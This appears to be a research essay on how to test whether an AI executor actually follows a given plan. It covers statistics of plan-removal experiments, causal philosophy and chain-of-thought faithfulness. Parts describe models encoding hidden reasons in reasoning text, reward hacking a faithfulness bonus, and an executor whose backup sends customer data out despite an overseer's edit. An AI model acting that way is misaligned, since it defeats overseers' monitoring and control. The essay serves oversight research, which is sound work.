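To apply this to an executor, a researcher could present the task before the plan and probe for the executor's intended edit at each point. If the probe finds the edit only after the relevant step of the plan, the executor probably didn't have its own solution beforehand, but it might still have worked out the same edit on its own while reading the plan. To test whether the edit came from the step, the researcher could replace the internal activity for that step with activity from a different plan.

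A linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form, and it can find information that doesn't control the model's behaviour. Jia and Mu trained probes that predicted with up to 86% accuracy whether an error would propagate, but when they shifted the model's activations along a single direction taken from a probe, the model's behaviour hardly changed.

The arithmetic problems were also unusually favourable, because the models needed several steps to solve them and worked examples showed them what format to use. Kudo and colleagues cite earlier work by Kyle Cox, who found that when a model can answer a question from general knowledge, as with some questions about sports, the answer is already readable at the end of the question. An executor on an easy task may likewise have its own solution ready before it reads the plan. Timing alone then can't show whether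 it used its own solution or the plan, and the researcher would still have to intervene on each.

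## What a null result does and does not support

When a researcher removes the plan, the executor's success rate goes from *w*, its rate with the plan, to *a*, its unaided rate. Since *w* can't exceed 1, the fall, *w* − *a*, can't exceed 1 − *a*. An executor that solves 95% of tasks unaided can lose at most 5 percentage points, however closely it follows its plans. If the plans work on only three-fifths of the tasks it can't solve unaided, it loses only 3 points.

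### A ceiling that comes down as models improve

Terminal-Bench-Science is a benchmark of 70 workflows from scientists' own research. When it came out in August 2026, the strongest model tested, Claude Opus 5, solved 30%. In November, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported 74.6% for Claude Mythos 5.2. If we treat these scores as success rates without a plan, removing a plan could have lowered the best model's success rate by at most 70 points in August and about 25 in November.

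The comparison is rough because the two scores may come from different software around the model. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores on the coding benchmark rose significantly after an upgrade to the scaffolding, environments and token limits. The rate *a* therefore depends on the set-up as well as the model, and a researcher should measure it in the same set-up she uses for the plan test.

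The ceiling also varies with the kind of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeed on their own at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involve writing code to run trained models. If these were the agents' success rates without a plan, removing a plan could lower the success rate by at most 21 percentage points on the first kind of task and 75 on the second.

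Faulty tests also limit how much better plans can raise a score. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of that benchmark, drawn from problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. The best score at the time was 80.9%. If no executor could pass the faulty tests, even perfect plans could raise that score by only about 3 points, rather than the remaining 19. The true limit is probably between 3 and 19 points, since an executor can pass a faulty test by luck or from memory.

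A misleading plan can push success below *a*, so the ceiling doesn't apply to it. Suppose an executor with *a* = 0.95 rejects 80% of misleading plans and fails whenever it accepts one. Its success rate is then 0.8 × 0.95 = 76%, 24 points below a perfect score with good plans. A null result from giving the executor plausible but wrong plans is therefore more informative than one from removing the plan, though an executor that is very good at spotting errors would also produce it.

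### Pairing the runs

To detect a small fall in performance, a researcher should run the same tasks with and without the plan. Some tasks are hard under both conditions, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that comparing each task with itself removes this shared variation from the difference.

Suppose an executor solves 95% of tasks with plans and 90% without. By Miller's formula, a researcher would need about 430 tasks per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, if each condition used a separate random set of tasks. She would need only about 150 tasks if both conditions used the same ones and every task that failed with a plan also failed without one.

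For pass-or-fail results, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends McNemar's test, which Liu and colleagues used to compare their coding agents' repeated runs. Let *b* be the number of tasks the executor solves only with the plan and *c* the number it solves only without it. If the plan makes no difference, *b* behaves like the number of heads in *b* + *c* tosses of a fair coin. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, describes this version, known as the exact McNemar test.

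If each changed result is equally likely to go either way, five changes all go the same way 6.25% of the time, and six do so 3.1% of the time. The exact test therefore can't reach the 5% level unless at least six results change. On a 70-task benchmark with *a* = 0.95, removing the plan can make only three or four tasks fail, so the test would give a null result even for an executor that took every step from its plans.

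The next table shows how many tasks are needed for an 80% chance of at least six changed results. It assumes the best case, in which the executor follows plans that always work and its results do not vary by chance.

| Unaided success rate | Largest possible fall | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70 points | 10 |
| 74.6% | 25.4 points | 30 |
| 90% | 10 points | 78 |
| 95% | 5 points | 157 |
| 99% | 1 point | about 790 |

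Real tests need more, because results change by chance. In Liu and colleagues' study of coding agents, at least a fifth of the issues switched between solved and unsolved under the same plan. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) shows that the power of a paired test depends on how often the two sets of results agree, as well as on the number of tasks and the size of the effect.

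Miller recommends running each task several times and averaging the results. In one of his examples, which has 198 questions, going from one run to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further runs help less and less, because they don't reduce the variation between tasks. He advises against lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, because this changes the model's behaviour. For example, a task the model solves 60% of the time can become one it always solves.

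A researcher can also start both runs from the same random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices, but this only partly controls for chance. Removing the plan slightly changes the probability of every later word, and one different word early in a run can change the rest of it. So she should also run the original plan twice with different seeds, to see how many results change when the plan stays the same.

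The standard error needs a further correction when tasks are related, because ten bugs from the same repository provide less information than ten from different repositories. Miller found that this correction tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

### No detected effect and no effect

Suppose an executor solves 96 of 100 tasks with a plan and 95 without one. It solves four tasks only with the plan and three only without it. The difference is not significant under McNemar's test. But the 95% confidence interval for the drop in success rate when the plan is removed runs from −4.2 to 6.2 percentage points. That includes both the 0 we would expect if the executor ignored its plans and the 5 we would expect if it followed perfect plans but had a backup method for solving tasks without them. The result therefore doesn't favor either explanation.

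A researcher needs an equivalence test to claim that removal has no effect that matters. She chooses in advance the smallest fall that would matter, called the margin, and then tries to show that the effect is smaller. In the usual version, the whole 90% confidence interval for the effect has to lie between minus the margin and plus the margin.

The margin has to be well below 1 − *a*. With *a* = 0.95 and a margin of 5 points, a follower with a backup could pass as unaffected if its plans worked on only some of the hard tasks. A margin of 2.5 points would be more reasonable, but if 7% of results change between runs, as in the example, the researcher needs about 960 tasks for an 80% chance of passing when the plan makes no difference.

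If no results change at all, the upper limit on the rate of change is simpler to calculate. It is about 3/*n* for *n* independent pairs, by the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If removal changes the result on a share *p* of tasks, the chance of seeing no changes in 100 pairs is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3%. A hundred unchanged pairs are therefore still consistent with removal changing the result on about 3% of tasks.

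*Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel* applies this calculation to RNA markers that seemed specific to liver cancer because they hadn't turned up in samples of normal tissue. By one criterion, the number of markers whose absence the data supported fell from 981 to 8. Most of the markers were so rare that a small set of normal samples would probably have missed them even if they were present in normal tissue.

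The rule also assumes that the test would have detected a change. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them. A plan test can be checked similarly by running it on an executor that is known to follow its plan, such as a simple script. If spoiling the plan doesn't change the script's score, a null result from a language model is uninformative.

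### Effects that cancel

An average effect of zero can also hide real effects, as when a plan helps an executor on ten tasks and hurts it on ten others. McNemar's test depends only on the balance between *b* and *c*, so it then gives the largest possible p-value, even if 20 of 100 results have changed. If two sets of runs with the same plan differ on only six tasks, the plan probably did matter. The researcher can then rerun the tasks that changed to see which ones the plan reliably helps and which it reliably harms.

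Statisticians meet the same problem in causal discovery, the attempt to work out a causal graph from data. Many of their methods rely on an assumption called faithfulness, which states that two variables are statistically independent only if the structure of the graph makes them so. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) gives a case where it fails:

- *Y* = *αX* + noise
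- *Z* = *βY* − *αβX* + noise

If *α* is 2 and *β* is 3, raising *X* by 1 raises *Y* by 2, which raises *Z* by 6. The direct route lowers *Z* by 6, so *X* and *Z* are independent although two causal routes connect them. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) recounts a medical example that Hesslow published in 1976. Birth control pills can cause thrombosis, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can also cause thrombosis. If the two effects were equally strong, women who took the pill would get thrombosis no more often than women who didn't.

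*Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) calls such cancellations a long-standing obstacle, and experiments don't entirely remove it. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) describes a weaker assumption for data from interventions, but even this requires a variable's effects to show up in everything causally downstream of it. A researcher who concludes from a null result that no causal path leads from the plan to the outcome makes the same assumption.

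Faithfulness is a poor assumption for any executor that might have a backup. The usual defence is that exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence, and in the pill example it would be. But an executor with a backup produces exact cancellation by design. On an easy task, removing the plan closes one route to success and opens the other, and the two effects cancel exactly every time.

"Faithful" has a different sense in research on language models, where written reasoning is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. The two senses are easy to confuse because both apply to the same experiments. Someone who infers from an unchanged answer that a model's reasoning is unfaithful in the language-model sense assumes faithfulness in the statistical sense.

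### What a null result is worth as evidence

A result is evidence for one explanation over another to the extent that it is more probable under the first. The ratio of the two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio. If an easy task is given without its plan, an executor that ignores plans succeeds, and so does one that follows plans but has a backup. Success has a probability of 1 under both explanations, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result should not change the researcher's confidence in either. Testing a thousand such tasks doesn't help, because the combined ratio is still 1.

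On a hard task with the plan left in, an executor that follows the plan might succeed with probability 0.8, since it sometimes makes mistakes in carrying out a good plan. One that ignores the plan might succeed by luck with probability 0.05. A single success would then give a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.05 = 16 in favour of the executor following the plan. A researcher who initially thought this had a 20% chance of being true (odds of 1 to 4) should now think it has an 80% chance (odds of 4 to 1). A failure would be weaker evidence, with a ratio of 0.95/0.2 = 4.75 in favour of the executor ignoring the plan.

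The ratio of 16 is only as reliable as the two probabilities used to calculate it. If the plan is hard to carry out and a follower would succeed only 30% of the time, the ratio falls to 6. The ratio also compares only two explanations. An executor that tries its own solution first would also turn to the plan on a hard task, so success there doesn't distinguish it from a follower.

Most tests mix easy and hard tasks, and a null result can be strong evidence if enough of the tasks are hard. Suppose plans always work, chance plays no part, and removing the plan changes no results. An executor that ignores plans would always produce this outcome. An executor that follows plans but has a backup would produce it only if the sample happened to contain no hard tasks. The probability of that is about *aⁿ* for *n* tasks, where *a* is the proportion of easy tasks.

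| Unaided success rate | Ratio in favour of ignoring, 20 tasks | Ratio in favour of ignoring, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.2 | about 38,000 |
| 95% | 2.8 | 169 |
| 99% | 1.2 | 2.7 |

So a null result can be informative. At *a* = 0.95, a hundred tasks with no changes would be good evidence against a follower with perfect plans. If the plans worked on only half of the hard tasks, though, the ratio would fall from 169 to about 13. At *a* = 0.99, the same null result would be weak evidence even with perfect plans.

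### An effect shows influence, not following

Positive results need just as much care. If success falls when the plan is removed, the cause may be something about the plan other than its steps. When a study makes many comparisons, the drop may also be chance. Testing seven altered plans on four models gives 28 comparisons, of which one or two would look significant at the 5% level even if no plan mattered. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, argues that claims about several models need both pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons.

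*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied a case in which removing text did more than remove its content. Qwen3-8B had to decide whether an assistant listening to a group conversation should speak or stay silent. Speaking was right about 13% of the time. The model can reason in writing before it decides, or answer directly.

The model spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent with reasoning off, and at 23.2% with reasoning on. Turning reasoning on also raised its score from 0.096 to 0.536 on a measure that gives equal weight to speaking and silence. By the but-for test, the reasoning was necessary. But switching it off also put the model into a different mode with a strong tendency to speak, so the difference doesn't show that the model had been using the content of its reasoning.

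To separate the two, Mendi and Bent kept the reasoning mode on and altered the reasoning text. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of decisions, and replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. They attribute much of the change to disruption of the format, which pushed the model back towards speaking, and they take the gap of 12.6 points (exact McNemar test, p < 10⁻⁷) as the effect of content.

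The gap is decent evidence that the first half of the reasoning affected decisions. The claim about format is less secure, because filler puts a block of text in place of the reasoning but removes its content, so some of the 40.3% could come from that loss. A paraphrase, one of the controls that *Plans Fade Fast* calls for, would help show how much of the effect comes from disruption.

Mendi and Bent then trained the model three times with a reward for correct decisions, using a different random seed each time. The gaps were 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 points. All three were statistically significant, but the second had the opposite sign from the other two. Each test therefore supports a conclusion only about the model it tested, not about the training method. To compare methods, a researcher has to treat each training run, rather than each test question, as one observation.

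A second reward gave the model a bonus when cutting its reasoning short changed its decision. This should have made the reasoning matter more, but the gaps after training were 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 points, all smaller than before training. Mendi and Bent suggest that a model can earn the bonus by depending on the presence of reasoning rather than on the reasoning's content. Developers who rewarded an executor for failing without its plan could get the same result.

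The study also produced a null result that came from the measure itself. Measures like the True-Thinking Score depend on changes in the probability of the final answer. This model was almost certain of its decision whether the reasoning was present, absent or corrupted, so its scores were close to zero. The score therefore couldn't distinguish genuine reasoning from explanations known to have come after the decision.

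### From results to conclusions

The table assumes valid original plans and enough runs to rule out chance, except where it says otherwise.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Removal has no significant effect, but the confidence interval includes both 0 and 1 − *a* | Nothing about how the executor uses its plan | Everything; the test was too small |
| Removal passes an equivalence test on easy tasks | Average success there doesn't depend on having the plan | Whether the executor ignores the plan, follows it with a backup, or runs both routes |
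| The success rate is unchanged, but more individual results change than in repeated runs with the same plan | The plan helps on some tasks and harms on others | Whether its steps or something else about it had these effects |
| The executor fails hard tasks with a plan that a script can carry out | It ignores the plan or can't carry it out | Which of the two |
| Success falls on removal, but filler restores it | The presence of extra text helps | Whether the executor also uses the plan's content |
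| Success falls on removal, and a paraphrase restores it but filler doesn't | The plan's content influences success | Whether the executor took the planned steps or only a fact or a goal from the plan |
| A misleading plan pushes success below *a* | The plan can lead the executor astray | Whether it relies on good plans when it could manage without them |
| Success is unchanged, but the actions change to match an altered plan | The plan's content directs the actions, and success doesn't depend on that particular version | Whether it also does so when plan and habit agree |
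| Neither success nor actions change on easy tasks, though the altered plan calls for different actions (nearly the result for the robot's waypoints) | The executor wasn't taking those steps from the plan | Whether it would use the plan on a hard task, or uses parts the researcher left alone |
| With the backup disabled, success depends on the plan | The executor can use the plan | Whether it does so when its own solution is available |

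## What it means to follow a plan

On an easy task, the follower with a backup takes every step from its plan but would have succeeded without one. Whether it counts as following the plan depends partly on what "following" means, and no experiment can settle that. If following requires success to depend on the plan, it isn't following, but there are at least three other accounts of what following requires.

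### Response, production and disposition

An interventionist would say that a model follows a plan if changing the plan would change the model's steps to match. This extends to plans the philosopher James Woodward's general account of causation in *Making Things Happen* (2003). In that account, roughly, one thing causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second.

On the interventionist view, whether a model follows its plan depends on which outcome is measured and how the plan is changed. Suppose the task is easy and the plan is replaced with a workable plan for a different edit. The follower makes a different edit but is just as successful, so it counts as following the plan when the outcome is the edit it makes, but not when the outcome is its success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* lists Woodward among the philosophers who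 treat such contrasts as part of causation itself.

Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), separates dependence from production, which is the relation between an event and whatever helped to bring it about. The two usually go together. Overdetermination involves production without dependence, as when Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's rock would have broken anyway. Hall also gives an example of dependence without production, in which Billy shoots down an enemy fighter that would have stopped Suzy from bombing her target. The bombing depends on what Billy did, but he does nothing to produce it.

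On a production account, an executor follows its plan if the plan helped to produce the steps it took. An executor that used its plan but had a backup therefore counts as following the plan, whatever it would have done without it. The working definition of following, that the plan's content produces the steps, is a production account.

Hall tentatively suggests a way to identify what produced an event when a backup makes this hard to tell. As with Lewis's quasi-dependence, we find a similar case without the backup and check whether the original process matches it. Hall admits that such matches are never perfect and leaves open how close they have to be. Language models vary from run to run, so a researcher would have to decide this before drawing a conclusion.

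Production also has trouble with prohibitions. Suppose the plan includes "leave the payment records alone". The executor follows this instruction by not changing the records, and on Hall's analysis nothing can produce an omission. An omission can only depend on something, so we would have to ask whether the executor would have changed the records without the instruction. We can't always say that the plan produced a decision to leave them alone, because the executor may never have made one. Overseers care a great deal about prohibitions, so we can't define following a plan as production alone.

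On a dispositional account, an executor follows a plan only if it would have carried out a different plan had it been given one. The follower with a backup also passes this test, provided the other plan is workable. Unfortunately, the executor that tries its own solution first passes too if we consider its dispositions in general, because it will carry out almost any plan when it gets stuck, even though it never uses the plan on an easy task.

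The accounts disagree about an executor that compares each planned step with what it would have done anyway, and uses the plan's version only when the two match. Hall imagines a rock flying toward a window while an alarm monitors its flight. Any deviation would trigger another process that breaks the same window, so whether the window breaks doesn't depend on any stage of the flight, but the rock still breaks it. In the same way, the executor may copy its commands from the plan, so that the plan produces its steps, although no edit to the plan would change what the executor does. The executor follows the plan on the production account but not on the other two. For anyone who wants to control the executor through its plan, the other two give the better answer.

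### Frankfurt's standby

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, attacked the principle that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. In his best-known example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black watches Jones and will step in, perhaps with a threat or by manipulating Jones's brain, if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black never intervenes. Frankfurt argues that Jones is as responsible as he would have been without Black, because Black played no part in why he acted.

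The follower with a backup has the same structure, with the plan in place of Jones's reasons and the executor's own solution in place of Black. Success was certain either way, but the plan explains how it came about. If Frankfurt is right about Jones, it would be odd to insist that an executor follows its plan only when success depends on the plan.

An earlier example in the paper is closer to the researcher's difficulty. Jones decides to do something, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. He might ignore the threat, panic and forget his decision, or take the threat seriously but still act on his original decision. Frankfurt concedes that in the last case it would be very hard to know whether Jones acted on his decision, the threat or both.

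John Martin Fischer built a theory of responsibility on such cases. In *Responsibility and the Actual Sequence*, Fischer (2012) holds that responsibility depends on the sequence of events that actually led to the action, whose relevant features can include dispositions. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book, Fischer and Ravizza apply the idea to the mechanism that produced the action. The agent has the control that responsibility requires if this mechanism is the agent's own and responds to reasons. To test whether it responds to reasons, we hold it fixed and ask what action it would have produced if there had been good reason to act differently.

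We can repair the dispositional account of following by holding fixed the process that operated in the original run and asking whether that process would have responded to a different plan. The follower with a backup was following its plan, because the process it used would have responded. If the plan fails and the backup takes over, a different process is operating, so the recovery doesn't count against the first one. The executor that tries its own solution first solved the easy task by a process that would have run the same way with any plan. It therefore wasn't following the plan on that task, even though it would use a plan on a hard one.

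*Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* (2022) explains that Fischer and Ravizza require the mechanism to recognise an understandable pattern of reasons, but to act on a sufficient reason in only one possible scenario. That may be enough for blame, since we blame people who could have listened to good reasons and rarely do. An overseer needs the executor to respond far more often, and would not be satisfied if it carried out only one altered plan in a hundred.

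The philosopher Carolina Sartorio raises a deeper objection. Frank and Insensitive Frank each shoot an enemy out of revenge. Frank would have held back if he had learned that his victim had five children to feed, but Insensitive Frank would not. The victims' children played no part in either shooting, so the two shootings seem to have the same causal history. If responsibility depends only on the actual history, it is hard to see why an unused disposition should make one man responsible and the other not.

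We can ask the same question about two executors that carry out a plan in the same way, when only one of them would have carried out a different plan if given one. *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* answers Sartorio with Lewis's view that we explain an event by giving information about its causal history, which we can do by citing a disposition even if it never manifests. This reply works quite well for executors. If an executor would have edited another file had the plan named one, that is evidence that it took the file's name from the plan. An experiment on what the executor would have done can therefore provide evidence about what produced the steps it took.

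### Where the comparison with Jones fails

Frankfurt can stipulate that Black did nothing and that Jones acted for his own reasons, but a researcher has to find out the corresponding facts about an executor. Unlike Jones, though, the executor can be run again.

Black also guarantees the same action, while an executor's backup usually guarantees only the same result, often by different steps. Some of Frankfurt's critics look for a similar difference in Jones's case. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* sets out their reply, known as the flicker of freedom. They argue that Black needs some sign that Jones is about to decide otherwise, and Jones could have given that sign, so he did have an alternative. Frankfurt's example of a sign is a twitch of the face, which seems a weak basis for responsibility. An executor's alternative may be an edit to a different file, which a researcher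 can easily record.

The comparison is weakest in treating the backup as idle. We could remove Black without changing anything Jones did. But when an executor interprets a plan, fills in its gaps and checks it for mistakes, it uses much of the knowledge it would use to solve the task alone. For example, a plan to "edit the settings file" leaves the executor to work out which line to change. So we may not be able to remove the backup without also damaging the executor's ability to follow the plan, or say exactly where one mechanism ends and the other begins.

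### What faithfulness requires

Researchers who study chains of thought have had much the same argument about faithfulness. The argument matters in practice because many people treat a chain of thought as an explanation of what the model did. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also presented them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did so.

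In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut a model's chains of thought short or added mistakes to them to see whether the answer changed. They reasoned that if the conclusion was already certain before the model wrote the chain, there was no strong reason to expect the chain to be faithful. In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), nostalgebraist replied that such experiments test whether a particular causal diagram holds, in which the question leads to the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer. According to nostalgebraist, this arrangement is neither necessary nor sufficient for the text to reflect how the model reached its answer.

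For a chain of thought to describe a model's reasoning accurately, it is neither necessary nor sufficient that the answer depends on the chain. It isn't necessary because the model might compute an easy answer internally, then write both an accurate chain and the answer from that computation. It isn't sufficient because the model could write an argument that appears to rest on one reason while its wording encodes another, and the answer could depend on the encoded reason.

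To illustrate tests that corrupt a model's reasoning, nostalgebraist imagines a psychology experiment. The experimenter asks you which language people speak in Paris, then takes control of your voice and makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian. You regain control just in time to say the last word. If you say "French", the experimenter classes you as unfaithful. The example shows that such a test can penalise honesty, not that the model's normal reasoning is faithful.

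The first half of nostalgebraist's argument also applies to plans when the same model writes and executes them. The plan and the steps may both come from the model's usual way of doing the task, in which case the plan will describe the steps accurately without having produced them. This is much less likely to explain why the steps match the plan when a person wrote the plan and it is unusual.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) defines two kinds of faithfulness for a driving model that describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names it and then outputs a path. Mechanistic faithfulness requires every influence on the path to pass through the text. If a researcher overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car must turn right, and the camera images must not be able to restore the original path. Behavioural faithfulness requires only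 that the parts agree. A second model, Pinocchio, checks whether five pairs agree, such as the scene and its description, or the named manoeuvre and the path.

The follower with a backup can't be mechanistically faithful in this sense, because the definition forbids extra routes and its own solution is one. The definition also rules out a car that uses its cameras to decide how sharply to turn, since it allows the car's path to depend only on the named manoeuvre. The definition is therefore a poor standard for following a plan. Xie and colleagues' robot arm, for example, usually failed when it relied too heavily on its targets and too little on its camera.

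Foutter and colleagues describe behavioural faithfulness as necessary but not sufficient for mechanistic faithfulness. They are right that it is not sufficient, since a model could write a consistent explanation and compute its path separately. But it is necessary only if each stage carries out the meaning of the one before, as their proof assumes. If a car always turned left after writing "turn right", every influence on the turn could pass through the text, yet the car's behaviour would still be inconsistent with it. Nostalgebraist's example of hidden encoding puts the proof's assumption in doubt.

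Training against Pinocchio made the text and the driving agree more often. On German roads, which the model hadn't trained on, all five pairs were consistent in 61.4% of cases, compared with 43.4% for a version trained only to predict the path. Google's Gemini supplied both Pinocchio's training labels and these scores, so some of the gain may reflect Gemini's particular judgments. The team also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The new model's reasoning and path both responded properly in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for a leading driving model, a difference of about two scenes.

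### Three questions an overseer may have

An overseer doesn't have to choose one account of following, since different questions call for different accounts. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, argues that no existing theory fully reduces causation to something else, but that some theories complement each other. Strevens, in *Causal Reality*, accepts much of Hall's distinction but proposes that production and dependence are two ways of talking about one underlying reality.

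**Would editing the plan change what the executor does?** This is a question about dependence, which Hall argues is what matters in decisions. He gives the example of a poor player who wants his team to win. The player can help to produce a win only by playing, but the team is more likely to win if he stays on the bench, so he should stay there. An overseer deciding whether to edit a plan also needs to know what difference the edit will make.

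To find out, a researcher should make the kind of edit the overseer would make, leave the backup available as in normal use, and record what the executor does. Disabling the backup would answer a different question. Suppose the overseer deletes a step that sends customer data to an outside company, but the executor sends the data anyway because its backup solution includes that step. The task succeeds, but the edit fails because of the backup. Something similar happened when Liu and colleagues removed bug reproduction from their plan and two of the coding agents often did it anyway. A backup that operates only when a planned step fails is much less worrying, because it would not override a workable edit.

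**Does the plan describe what the executor did?** To check compliance, the researcher only has to compare the plan with a complete record of the run. An unused backup doesn't affect the result. If the executor used its backup, the record will contain steps that weren't in the plan, and the overseer needs to know about them whether or not the task succeeded.

Plans leave things out, so the overseer also has to decide which omissions matter. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a common test of written reasoning mistakes incompleteness for unfaithfulness. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR asks whether the reasoning contains enough information for developers to monitor a model, which is a more useful standard than completeness. A four-phase plan for fixing a bug can omit most of the commands and still describe the work adequately, unless one of the omitted commands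 deletes a database.

**Did the plan produce what the executor did?** This question matters most when something has gone wrong. If an executor deletes the wrong folder because the plan named it, the planner needs fixing and whoever approved the plan shares the blame, even if the executor would have deleted the same folder without the plan. Hall makes a similar point about people, who may care whether their own actions brought about a bad outcome even if it was going to happen anyway.

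An unused backup doesn't change whether the model followed its plan, but it makes success rates nearly useless for finding out. The researcher has to compare the steps of the original run with those of runs that had no plan or no backup. If the steps all match, the researcher may have to look inside the model. Further runs that change a detail of the plan, such as the name of the file, can provide supporting evidence.

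The kind of backup can also affect how much credit a precaution deserves. Hall discusses a catcher who stops a ball on its way to a window. We don't think she saved the window if there was a brick wall in front of it, but we tend to think she did if there was only a second catcher behind her. Similarly, suppose a plan has the executor check a file for errors before uploading it. The check seems to have prevented nothing if the server rejects faulty files anyway, but we are more inclined to credit the plan if the only other safeguard was the executor's habit of checking its uploads. Hall offers a possible explanation for such judgments but calls the problem unfinished business.
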